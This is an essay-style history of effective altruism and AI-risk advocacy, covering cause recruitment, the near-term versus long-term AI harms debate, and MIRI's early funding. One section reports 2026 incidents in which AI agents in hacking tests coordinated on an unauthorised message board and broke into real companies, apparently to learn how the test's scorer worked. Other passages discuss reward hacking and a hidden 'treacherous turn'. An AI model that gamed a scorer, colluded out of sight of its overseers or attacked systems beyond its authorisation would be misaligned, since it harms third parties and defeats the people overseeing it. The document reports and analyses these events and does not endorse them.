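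Yudkowsky wanted groups with different aims to teach people to reason well, and to accept that some of those people would then support other causes. Each group would lose some converts to the other groups and gain some from them. The groups would have to stop arguing about priorities in public, although they could continue in specialised forums. If one group took recruits without mentioning the other groups' projects, the others could stop mentioning it in their shared materials.

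This only appears to conflict with his advice to buy warm feelings and results separately, because the two essays are about different people. A donor who has already decided to do the most good she can should send her money where it achieves that, but an advocate talking to the public can't assume anyone in the audience has made that decision.

Yudkowsky offered no figures, and the effect could be good for the movement while hurting some of its organisations. Suppose a donor gives $100 a year to a malaria charity. After hearing about AI risk, she gives $90 to malaria and $40 to AI. Her total giving has risen by $30, but the malaria charity has lost $10. It would have reason to object, unless the AI charities were also sending it donors.

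### Effective altruism as a test

Effective altruism comes close to what Yudkowsky wanted. Its members share a method but disagree about causes. Klein observed that some distribute bed nets because randomised trials show that they save lives cheaply, while others worry about AI because it could end humanity. He thought nobody represented both sides better than Karnofsky.

Global health is much easier to explain to a stranger than AI risk. Karnofsky told The New York Times that a bed net costs about $5 and that a few thousand dollars spent on nets prevents a death. Someone who joins the movement because of the nets will meet people who work on AI, hear their arguments and perhaps change careers. If this happens often, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to support global health, because it brings recruits to AI risk.

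Some members complain of a bait and switch, in which the introductory talk is about malaria and everything after it is about AI. A newcomer who thought she had joined a movement against poverty might reasonably feel misled. When the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, published a second edition of its handbook in 2018, readers objected that it gave far too much space to the long-term future and too little to poverty and animals.

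Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the recruiter believes. GiveWell recommends bed nets because it wants people to buy them, and it deceives nobody if some of its donors later become interested in AI. But an organiser who thinks global health hardly matters, and talks about it only to attract recruits, is doing what critics of the proposed robot-safety institute warned against in 2010. He could ask himself whether he would be pleased if a recruit worked on malaria for the rest of her life. Yudkowsky's arrangement requires him to be pleased with that outcome, since he had accepted that many of his recruits would never take up his own project.

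Surveys suggest that people do move in this direction. In 2019 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that Wildeford co-founded, asked effective altruists whether they had changed their main cause since joining the movement. About four in ten had. More than half of those who changed had previously prioritised global poverty, and more than half had moved towards the long-term future, a category that includes AI. At least a fifth of all respondents had therefore moved from global poverty to another cause.

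This is weaker evidence for recruitment than it looks. The survey reached people who were still involved, so it missed anyone who joined for global health, disliked the discussion of AI and left. It also cannot show how many would have discovered AI risk without the movement. Karnofsky is an obvious example of someone who moved from global health to AI, but he was already arguing about existential risk on GiveWell's blog in 2010. He changed his mind after years of argument, and probably did not need global health work to introduce him to the subject.

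Recruitment through global health counts as a spillover only if it brings in people whom AI organisations couldn't have reached themselves. This was more plausible in 2013, when few people had heard of AI risk, than it is now, when the subject is constantly in the news and a worried student can go directly to an AI safety group. Global health may still attract people who would never have gone to such a group, but funders should probably measure how many before they fund malaria nets for the sake of AI.

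### How the money and advice are divided now

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, decided in 2025 to concentrate on helping the transition to artificial general intelligence go well. It had previously promoted a wider range of causes, and it kept its older material online. The change fits a division of labour in which organisations specialise while the movement stays broad. But many people discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, so the movement will stay broad only if other organisations advise those who want to work on poverty or animals. The change also makes it less likely that readers will be drawn in by one cause and then steered towards another, because they can see from the start what the organisation thinks is most important.

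Coefficient Giving still funds both kinds of work, keeping global health and wellbeing separate from global catastrophic risks, which include AI. It has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, but that total does not show whether the long-term share ever reached the half that Open Philanthropy expected in 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024) introduces a paper on how its staff rank causes within the health and wellbeing portfolio. Staff can rank one health programme above another in this way without deciding how many prevented cases of malaria equal a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

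When Coefficient Giving changed its name, it also put more emphasis on working with other donors. In 2016, Karnofsky had given this as a reason to diversify, because a funder that knows several fields can help people who share its general approach but prefer a different cause. Those donors may also divide some causes among themselves, with one funding vaccines and another funding AI research.

The OpenAI Foundation has promised to spend $25 billion on health and AI resilience, about six times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. The announcement did not specify a split between health and resilience. With that much to give, the foundation will reach diminishing returns in any one cause sooner than Open Philanthropy did, so it has a better reason to support more than one. But much of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, and its resilience spending is meant to protect people from the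 risks of a technology OpenAI sells. Unlike Tuna and Moskovitz, who could choose between malaria and AI as outsiders to both, the foundation would have some responsibility for AI risk even if health were the better use of its money.

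## The case for treating present and future AI harms together

A company that sells AI is accountable for the harm its systems already do, and many researchers think this harm should come before any talk of extinction. Others want one programme to address both. In this dispute, "near-term work" means work on present AI harms, such as biased software and exploited workers, and neither side says much about humanitarian problems such as malaria or poor nutrition.

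### Present harms first

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, gave a well-known statement of this view in her 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings about superintelligence by people such as Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars, and that "this hand-wringing is a distraction from the very real problems" with AI today. Her main concern was discrimination by algorithms used in workplaces, courts and advertising. She added that "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here", while the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, for whom it was perhaps the biggest threat.

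The quarrel grew in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models, and four of that paper's authors, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, objected. In a statement published by DAIR (2023), a research institute that Gebru founded, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they thought it focused on imaginary minds and ignored how companies were already taking people's data, exploiting workers and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted the law to require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold them responsible for what their products produce. "Accountability properly lies not with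 the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, makes a more philosophical version of this case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists reason about them. They object that longtermists take a probability of AI catastrophe based on experts' personal judgement and multiply it by the number of future lives as if it had been measured. They also object to treating the arrival of artificial general intelligence as a given, when governments could promote or prevent it. MIRI would agree with this second objection, since it wants governments to prevent artificial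 general intelligence.

Loi and colleagues also charge that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to discuss. It threatens their profits only if AI escapes control, and then profits no longer matter. A company can also point to its safety research when somebody asks about emotional manipulation or energy use. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list other advantages. Talk of extinction advertises how powerful the product is, which attracts investors and recruits. Frightened regulators may turn to the companies for advice and write rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Rules that apply only to extinction-level systems also don't restrict a company's other products.

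The charge that warnings of extinction serve AI companies is probably partly true, but a warning can be correct even if companies profit from it. The charge also fits some advocates badly, since no AI company would gain from the worldwide shutdown that MIRI wants. The philosopher Huw Price replied to a *Nature* editorial that had made the same accusation. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argued that the worse a possible accident is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. Anyone who dismisses a warning of human extinction therefore has to show that extinction is extremely unlikely, and evidence about who benefits from the warning doesn't show that. His principle is a good reason not to ignore the risk, but it doesn't settle how much attention to take from problems such as biased software. Price himself saw no reason to neglect either.

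### Redrawing the line

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to see near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. One connection is that technology is hard to replace once people have adopted it, so decisions about today's systems may limit later choices.

Baum had proposed a year earlier that the two camps should reconcile. He called them "presentists", who think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who think it should go to AI that might transform the world. Each camp includes "societalists", who think AI should be developed for the good of society, and "intellectualists", who think it should be developed for its own sake. Baum wanted the societalists in both camps to join forces against the intellectualists. An engineer who only wants to build a better image classifier is a presentist but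 also an intellectualist, so he would not be an ally of either Crawford or Bostrom.

The two camps also share more moral ground than they seem to. People oppose racial bias in sentencing because they think everyone's life counts equally. Baum thought it ironic that some futurists extend the same principle to everyone who will ever live and conclude that biased sentencing hardly matters beside the survival of the species.

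Baum expected each of his three shared activities to help with both present and future harms. If AI researchers come to think it normal to ask how their work affects people, the habit may last until they are building the systems that now seem remote. Norms against slavery and racism have lasted in this way. Some researchers who start out concerned about bias may also go on to think about future generations, as many futurists did. Since most AI researchers work on existing systems, Baum thought even a futurist might do best to talk to them about present harms.

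Technical research can reduce both present and future harms when it addresses a fault that present and future systems share. A government that hires people who understand AI to regulate self-driving cars will still have them when more dangerous systems arrive. Baum also suggested wording laws generally enough to outlast changes in technology, for instance by requiring designers to choose the design that benefits society more. Courts would struggle to enforce such a law. His other suggestion, permanent institutions to govern AI, looks more practical.

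In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed a legal idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. A civil-rights lawyer and a researcher worried about extinction could both back a law requiring independent tests of AI systems, and neither would have to persuade the other to share their concerns.

Baum's new line is weak because almost everyone now claims to be on the right side of it. OpenAI says it builds AI for humanity's benefit. "Accelerationists" such as the investor Marc Andreessen think that AI will do enormous good and that the main danger is excessive caution. By Baum's definition they are all societalists. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, draws a more useful line between accelerationists and everyone who thinks AI companies should proceed more carefully. He uses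 "AI ethics" for the field that studies present harms and "AI safety" for the field that studies existential risk.

The philosopher Émile Torres distrusts that alliance because he expects safety researchers to join the accelerationists as soon as they believe they can control a superintelligent machine. Häggström, whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, rejects this but concedes that it describes some people fairly well. The heads of the leading AI companies have signed warnings about extinction while racing to build more powerful systems. The two fields could still work together as long as they want the same restraints.

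### What the two labels mix together

Part of the disagreement comes from the words "near-term" and "long-term", which people use to mean several things at once. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) separates four dimensions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how well people understand them, and how large they are. Each is a matter of degree. This table applies them to biased sentencing software and to a dictatorship that uses AI surveillance to suppress all opposition permanently.

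| | Biased sentencing software | Permanent dictatorship through AI surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the AI | Existing | Existing, or somewhat better |
| When the effects occur | Now, though a long sentence can also harm a prisoner's children | Now for the people it watches, and for centuries if the regime lasts |
| Certainty | Journalists have documented it | Speculative |
| Scale | Many people in one country | Potentially all future generations |

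Biased sentencing is a near-term problem in nearly every sense. The AI-enabled dictatorship is near-term in that it requires no superintelligent machine, but its scale is long-term because it would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Someone who sorts problems into near-term and long-term could easily overlook it. Prunkl and Whittlestone chose to study the lasting effects of current and slightly better systems because other researchers had neglected those effects.

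The labels can also lead people to answer arguments nobody made. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not require superhuman AI to come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

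By 2024, many experts expected that AI might soon rival humans for control. Häggström proposed abandoning the term "long-term" because estimates of when this might happen had fallen from decades to years, especially among people at the leading AI companies.

Clearer terms do not resolve every disagreement. Some people want to work on the largest possible harms and others on the best understood, but the largest harms are usually poorly understood. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension is a major cause of the division between the camps. They hope to find problems that are fairly large and fairly well understood, but anyone who finds one must still decide how much certainty to give up for greater scale.

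### How present AI could make extinction more likely

A stronger argument for a joint programme is that present AI harms may themselves raise existential risk. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or people less able to respond to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might leave most of humanity alive but push governments to build or use far worse weapons.

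Proponents trace several paths from existing AI to catastrophe. Rivalry between states over AI may lead developers to cut corners on safety, and the habit could persist until someone builds a machine that nobody can control. The same rivalry could raise tensions between nuclear powers and draw money away from work on other dangers. If the AI that chooses what people see on social networks spreads false claims about vaccines, a future pandemic could kill more people. A divided public may also elect politicians who cannot agree on laws against any of these threats. The most direct path is from surveillance to a permanent dictatorship.

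The value of working on a risk factor depends on how much difference the factor makes:

fall in total risk = fall in the chance of the factor × (risk with the factor − risk without it)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of an existential catastrophe is 12 per cent if states race to build AI and 6 per cent if they don't. A treaty that makes a race 10 percentage points less likely cuts the total risk by 0.6 points. Suppose also that the risk from pandemics is 0.11 per cent if misinformation is widespread and 0.10 per cent if it isn't. Making widespread misinformation 10 points less likely then cuts the risk by 0.001 points. Among eight billion people, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, enough to justify a large campaign. But the treaty saves 48 million, so a funder who cares only about extinction should look at the treaty first.

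Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not put numbers on their paths, and they call any comparison of the paths speculative. They guess that rivalry between states matters most, because it affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider, while surveillance affects one. They also leave out most of the ways AI might reduce these risks, so they cannot show whether present AI makes extinction more likely on balance.

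Their strongest path supports a joint programme less than it first appears to. An arms race is a present problem, but it was not Crawford's or Gebru's main complaint, and biased sentencing has no clear place on the path. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* tries to make the connection by warning that bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in extreme inequality. That would be terrible, but not necessarily an existential catastrophe.

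Loi and colleagues describe another route, in which human rights violations weaken democracies and weak democracies fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe from a machine with the wrong goals, and complain that longtermists give it far less attention. They admit that their suspicion of bias needs empirical research. A long chain of causes is less likely than it sounds, since three steps that each have a 30 per cent chance have less than a 3 per cent chance of all happening. But the argument for catastrophe from a superintelligent machine also depends on several steps, so longtermists cannot dismiss the democratic route for that reason alone.

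### A technical problem with both kinds of victim

Baum's example of research that serves both aims is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues about unintended harm from AI systems. Amodei said in an interview that the problems it describes mattered for both near-term and long-term AI, and that people from both camps had praised the paper.

One of the problems is reward hacking. Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they train a system to raise a score that usually correlates with it. The system may then raise the score without doing what they wanted. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess could collect the reward by closing its eyes.

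Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe something similar on social networks, where companies train systems to maximise the time people spend. Suppose a reader spends five minutes on an article he is glad to have read and eight minutes on a post that makes him furious. A system that counts minutes will show him more posts like the second, even if he later wishes he had never seen it. A more capable system that writes its own posts might find one that keeps him angry for an hour, because it would have the same faulty score but more ways to exploit it.

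A method that gave systems better scores to optimise, or warned people when a score no longer served its purpose, could protect both someone reading a social network today and a future society that relied on much more powerful machines. The reader's case is easier because researchers can ask him a week later whether he regrets the hour he spent. Häggström also worries that a machine might behave well only until nobody could stop it, which Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". If a method works only because people notice the system misbehaving, its success on social networks is weak evidence that it would work on such a machine.

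### Where the priorities conflict

Bristow and colleagues find a lot of common ground between the camps. Both think technology companies take responsibility too lightly, and both want regulation and assessments of a system's likely effects. Bristow and colleagues also say that progress for one camp is likely to be progress for the other. This is too hopeful as a general rule, because the camps can want opposite things even from the same law.

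For example, Gebru and her co-authors want companies to publish the designs of their models so that outsiders can find faults and hold the builders to account. Someone who fears catastrophe may want the most capable designs kept secret, because anyone who can read them may be able to copy them. A company could show its designs only to a regulator, but then the artists and workers who complain about the system would have to trust the regulator.

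The number of AI companies is another source of conflict. Three large developers are easier to inspect than three hundred small ones, so a strict licensing system may suit people worried about losing control of AI, but it would also increase the concentration of power that the DAIR statement condemned. A law that covers only the most capable systems will also miss sentencing software, which can do great harm with very simple statistics.

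Staff time is also scarce, and a joint agenda can hide how an organisation divides it. Suppose an institute with ten researchers promises to work on present and future harms. A director who ranks projects by expected lives saved may assign all ten to extinction risk and none to discrimination. A director who puts people already suffering first could do the reverse. Supporters of the neglected cause would still see it in the mission statement and might not ask who was working on it.

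Loi and colleagues think this will keep happening as long as longtermists use expected value. The two views conflict, they write, "because one framework is designed to override the other". Häggström's partial answer is to use the argument from future generations less in public, though he still accepts it, since AI might kill the people now alive within years. This makes the case easier to accept but hardly changes the ranking, because in expectation even a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive outweighs nearly any present AI harm. On a rights-based view, this calculation has less force, because benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. A funder unsure which view is right could reserve money for each, as Open Philanthropy did with its buckets.

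Bristow and colleagues recommend that an organisation give different teams responsibility for different concerns. This makes a neglected cause easier to spot, because everyone can see that its team has no staff. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask researchers to state the assumptions behind their priorities. Supporters of the imaginary institute would then at least know what its director believes.

Most people may also not need to work on both. In an article for the Future of Life Institute (2018), Viktoriya Krakovna argued that the two fields attract different people, since someone who cares mainly about social justice will tend to choose algorithmic bias anyway. She saw little competition for talent or funding. If she was right, separate organisations could share research on problems such as reward hacking and pursue the rest on their own. She thought that giving almost all the airtime to current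 concerns could in theory solve the competition for media attention. The Institute's 2023 letter did not follow that approach, but the early studies that Häggström cites do not suggest that publicity for future risks hurt work on current harms.

### The agents that attacked real companies

In the summer of 2026, one of the long-term risks from AI became a present one. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it moved to contain them (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026).

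METR, an independent group that measures what AI systems can do, published its own investigation the same month, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

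Anthropic was involved as well as OpenAI. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

These attacks are near-term on all four dimensions that Prunkl and Whittlestone describe. Existing systems carried them out, the harm was immediate, investigators have documented it, and it was far smaller than a catastrophe. But the attacks also resemble the harm without malice that the Singularity Institute warned about in 2010.

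They are much weaker evidence that a machine would kill everyone. The agents were taking a hacking test, so it is less surprising that they hacked something, and OpenAI was able to contain them. But harmful, unauthorised action by AI agents is no longer purely hypothetical, because there is now a case with a named victim.

Someone who puts present harms first can explain the attack without mentioning superintelligence. A company ran a dangerous test with poor safeguards, and another company suffered for it. On the DAIR statement's principle, OpenAI is responsible rather than its agents. A safety researcher may be more interested in why the agents coordinated, but she has equally good reason to want prompt disclosure, outside investigators and penalties for the builder. This is the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas hoped for. It also fits the blogger Scott Alexander's argument, in a December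 2022 passage quoted by Häggström, that people who wanted less racist AI and people who wanted to survive it had the same problem, that "the world's leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs".

The attacks also weaken the claim that companies can discuss loss of control without consequences for themselves. Loi and colleagues had assumed in 2025 that uncontrollable AI would not harm a company until it caused a catastrophe for everyone. After the attacks, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It later shelved the planned release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

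Only some of the work on present and future AI harms now overlaps. A team that learns how to keep agents inside a test environment protects companies such as Hugging Face today and may help prevent something much worse. That work does nothing for a defendant whom biased software has marked as dangerous. It also doesn't settle the hardest question for safety researchers, which is how to detect a system that hides its intentions. The July agents left behind tens of thousands of messages and files, but a system capable of a treacherous turn would try to leave nothing suspicious for METR to find.

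## How early choices shaped funding and message

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to build the kind of machine it warned about in 2010. Until 2006, its tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That purpose did not include general humanitarian work or work on present AI harms.

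Sinick thought the Institute's tone reduced support for the cause. Its aim, its name, and its choice of donors and readers could also have reduced it. Large sums for work on AI risk first arrived in 2015, and most went to other organisations.

### From building AI to warning about it

The Institute wanted its AI to be "Friendly" from the start, but Yudkowsky later admitted that he had not really believed it could go wrong. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (September 2008), he dated his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw what they would have done. He compared his earlier self to a teenager who knows that people die in car accidents but doesn't bother with a seat belt. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history by Campos and Schiff, dates the Institute's change of course to 2005. Both dates could be right,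 since an organisation may take longer to change than its founder.

Yudkowsky thought that people who wanted to build general AI respected working code, or at least a promise to write some once funded. If you admit ignorance and say you aren't ready to write code, he warned, "your status drops like a depleted uranium balloon". The Institute cancelled its programming language, Flare, in 2003. In 2011, its staff were explaining to Karnofsky why they had so little to show.

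One commenter on the essay was apparently Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later. He expected making AI friendly to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on safety first would probably lose the race. He also thought people who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important things. Another reader replied that there was no point in building powerful AI sooner without knowing that the result would be good.

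The Institute's message was less clear than Yudkowsky's essay. In 2008 it was supporting OpenCog, a project to build general AI run by its director of research, Ben Goertzel. In 2011 its staff told Karnofsky that a project to build a friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team. The mission it adopted in 2013 still allowed for building such an AI "as necessary".

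Because the Institute hoped to solve the problem itself before anyone else built a dangerous machine, outsiders held it to a higher standard, and Karnofsky could reasonably ask for signs of extraordinary ability. The Institute's lack of patents and products would have mattered less if it had only tried to persuade other people to be careful.

### The Summits and a few donors

"Singularity" was a name for the moment when AI progress suddenly accelerates far beyond human ability. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director of the Singularity Institute in November 2011, thought its name was one reason people believed its case depended on such a jump. He disagreed with them in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, arguing that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds, whether the change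 was sudden or gradual.

It also advertised the Singularity Summit, which the Institute held every year from 2006 to 2012. The first took place at Stanford University. By 2011 the Summit earned slightly more than it cost. Muehlhauser credited it with attracting Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who later wrote about the singularity.

The Summit's audience did not necessarily share the Institute's fears. People had pointed Karnofsky to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as impressive supporters, but after watching them speak at Summits he thought that both disagreed with the Institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from openness and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected that they supported the Institute because of the Summit, or because they liked ambitious technology.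 If he was right, the Summit raised money from people whose support could not help the Institute persuade a sceptic. However, he was judging only from their talks, and said that clear statements from the two men would shift his view.

The Institute depended heavily on Thiel. In February 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that they were spending about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel had given $250,000 of that, or between about a third and a half. Without his money, the Institute would have fallen $50,000 to $250,000 short of its costs. Its highest salary at the time was Yudkowsky's, at $80,000. Thiel had begun in the winter of 2005–06 by matching other people's gifts up to $100,000. Five years later, Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans matched gifts up to $125,000.

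Because the Institute relied on so few donors, a single conversation could secure a year's funding. These relationships also gave it some influence over where rich people put their money. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. Hassabis and Legg might well have found the money elsewhere. But the Institute had refused to write translation programs for fear of speeding up AI, and the introduction probably sped it up more than any such program would have.

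### A small technical readership

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the Institute needed bright programmers and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract them. He wrote the material as blog posts instead, and founded LessWrong in February 2009. Many visiting fellows first heard of the Institute there. At least four of the Institute's major donors in 2013 first encountered it through the Harry Potter story he began in 2010.

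The readers were few, but they worked in an industry that was making people rich. Around January 2014, Jed McCaleb, who had created the digital currency Ripple, gave $500,000 worth of the currency to the Institute, by then called MIRI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum currency, gave $763,970 to its 2017 fundraiser. A charity that had spent those years appealing to the general public might have found more supporters, but probably fewer who could give that much.

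Yudkowsky's essays and tone did not shut the Institute out of academia altogether. The third edition of the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, came out in December 2009 and discussed Yudkowsky and Friendly AI. Muehlhauser pointed out that it left out machine ethics, an older and much larger academic field. Russell later became one of the most prominent academics to warn about the risk. One textbook is not enough to tell how many other professors had dismissed the Institute as a group of bloggers.

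### Karnofsky's review and the reply

In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong. He judged that, given the Institute's finances at the time, withholding money was "likely better for its mission" than giving it. He did not want to cut off all its funding, and thought the case for giving it some money was stronger than for giving it as much as it had. He said donors committed to reducing existential risk could put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend grants later. Including "existential risk" in the fund's name would let other groups know that money was available.

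Some of his objections were to the Institute's theory. The Institute assumed that an advanced AI would be an agent, which acts on the world to achieve a goal, whereas he thought most software was a tool. Google Maps calculates several routes and displays the best, but it doesn't drive the car or trick anyone into taking that route. He saw no reason why a much more intelligent program could not work the same way, and was bothered that the Institute had published almost nothing on the possibility. He also thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

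The rest of his case concerned the Institute itself. It existed partly to raise awareness, yet had not clearly answered his basic objections. It had few impressive endorsements. Its staff seemed to believe they were more rational than other people, and when outsiders rejected their arguments, they tended to blame the outsiders' reasoning rather than check their own. They seemed to spend most of their time blogging and teaching rationality instead of working on AI theory. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from the Institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

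Karnofsky objected to the Institute and its approach, not to its cause. He considered existential risk a promising cause and planned to investigate it further. He did not criticise the Institute for neglecting health, poverty or the harm from existing AI. He did want it to develop useful inventions, but as a test of its staff rather than as a service to the public.

Muehlhauser had seen a draft and told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this strongly in the Institute's favour. In his full reply that July, Muehlhauser said two former employees had taken the money. The Institute had won court judgments ordering them to repay it all, and had recovered several thousand dollars. At least three staff members and an outside treasurer now checked the accounts. He agreed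 that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements, and said as far as he knew it had never tried very hard to get them.

On tools and agents, Muehlhauser relied mostly on a separate reply by Yudkowsky, who argued that tools had hidden dangers too. Muehlhauser added that agents would be powerful and therefore profitable, so even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might build an agent. He was right about the incentive, since AI companies now compete to sell agents. But Karnofsky had partly anticipated the argument. He thought that a team reckless enough to release an agent to win a race would not stop to apply a theory of friendliness either, so the right protection would be security measures that prevented anyone from launching an agent.

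They also disagreed about what withholding money would do. Karnofsky thought it would give the Institute a reason to improve. Muehlhauser admitted that the Institute had "concentrated some bad reputation" which a new organisation could start without. But it had donors, public attention and years of practice in explaining a cause that sounds like science fiction, and he thought it would be easier to reform than to replace. Reform costs money, however, and he noted that donors do not find it exciting. A donor who waited for better accounts before giving could make it harder for the Institute to pay for them. The case for taking that risk depended on whether the Institute's leaders would have made the changes anyway.

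### Reforms and a new name

The Institute's reforms began before Karnofsky's review, though the review may have strengthened Muehlhauser's position. Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011, was in charge by November, and had improved the financial controls before he replied to Karnofsky. The Institute was also publishing a strategic plan and regular progress reports. Karnofsky called these improvements in his review, but complained that their only clear goals were basic ones, such as designing a new website.

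The Institute made further changes after the review. It began a monthly newsletter in August 2012, held its first workshop on the mathematics of AI reasoning in November, and completed the sale of the Summit to Singularity University in December. MIRI says its new website, launched in February 2013, included a transparency page and a list of its top contributors.

The Institute's official reason for changing its name was that it had agreed to do so when it sold the Summit, so that people would not confuse it with the buyer (MIRI, 2013). *The Singularity Wars*, a supporter's account, reports that Singularity University bought the whole "Singularity" brand. Its graduates had already begun to say "I was at Singularity last week", as others might say they had been at Harvard.

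The Institute chose a new name that would suit academics. Researchers had told it that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and advised a general one because its activities might change. "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI) did not describe the Institute's work in detail, which MIRI considered an advantage. It compared the name with those of the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute. Its stated mission remained "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society".

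The new MIRI had a narrower audience. Its media director left in January 2013, after the sale of the Summit, and in April MIRI announced it would do more mathematics and less public outreach. Within two years AI risk was getting far more public attention, but MIRI no longer had a large conference of its own.

The reforms had no dramatic effect on the Institute's income. It received $631,794 in 2009, under its old name, and had revenue of $1,237,557 in 2014 as MIRI. If the 2014 figure includes McCaleb's $500,000, the rest was about $740,000, roughly a sixth more than in 2009.

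### The first large grants

Jaan Tallinn, the MIT professor Max Tegmark and three others founded the Future of Life Institute in spring 2014. In January 2015 it brought leading AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and similar groups. Many prominent researchers then signed its open letter, which called for more work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, about eight times MIRI's revenue for the previous year.

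More than 300 teams applied to the Future of Life Institute's grant programme, together asking for nearly $100 million. That July, the institute announced grants totalling about $7 million to 37 of them. Open Philanthropy contributed about $1.2 million to the programme, its first large grant for AI safety.

The call for proposals covered both future and present AI. Applicants could propose work on proving that a program meets its specification, keeping human control of a running system, legal liability for self-driving cars, privacy, or how a society could flourish with few jobs. The first large grant programme was therefore open to research on present AI harms, but not to general humanitarian work. Musk gave the money before researchers applied, so their response to this broad list can't have influenced his decision. The list may still have made it easier for mainstream academics to take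 part.

In a 2015 review, Open Philanthropy explained its interest in AI risk. Its staff had talked to three senior computer scientists, including Russell, in early 2014 to find out why the field had paid so little attention to the arguments. They paused this work when they heard about the Puerto Rico conference, which they attended. The open letter impressed them, though they were not sure how many signatories had meant to endorse research on losing control of AI. The staff thought the danger deserved to be taken more seriously if the signatories had meant to endorse that research. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the danger were failing to do so, which was also a reason to prepare.

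The two halves of this argument support different conclusions, though together they can sound impossible for any evidence to defeat. Informed signatures are evidence that the risk is real, while careless ones show only that few experts are examining it. A funder has reason to care about both, but careless signatures should not make her think a catastrophe more likely.

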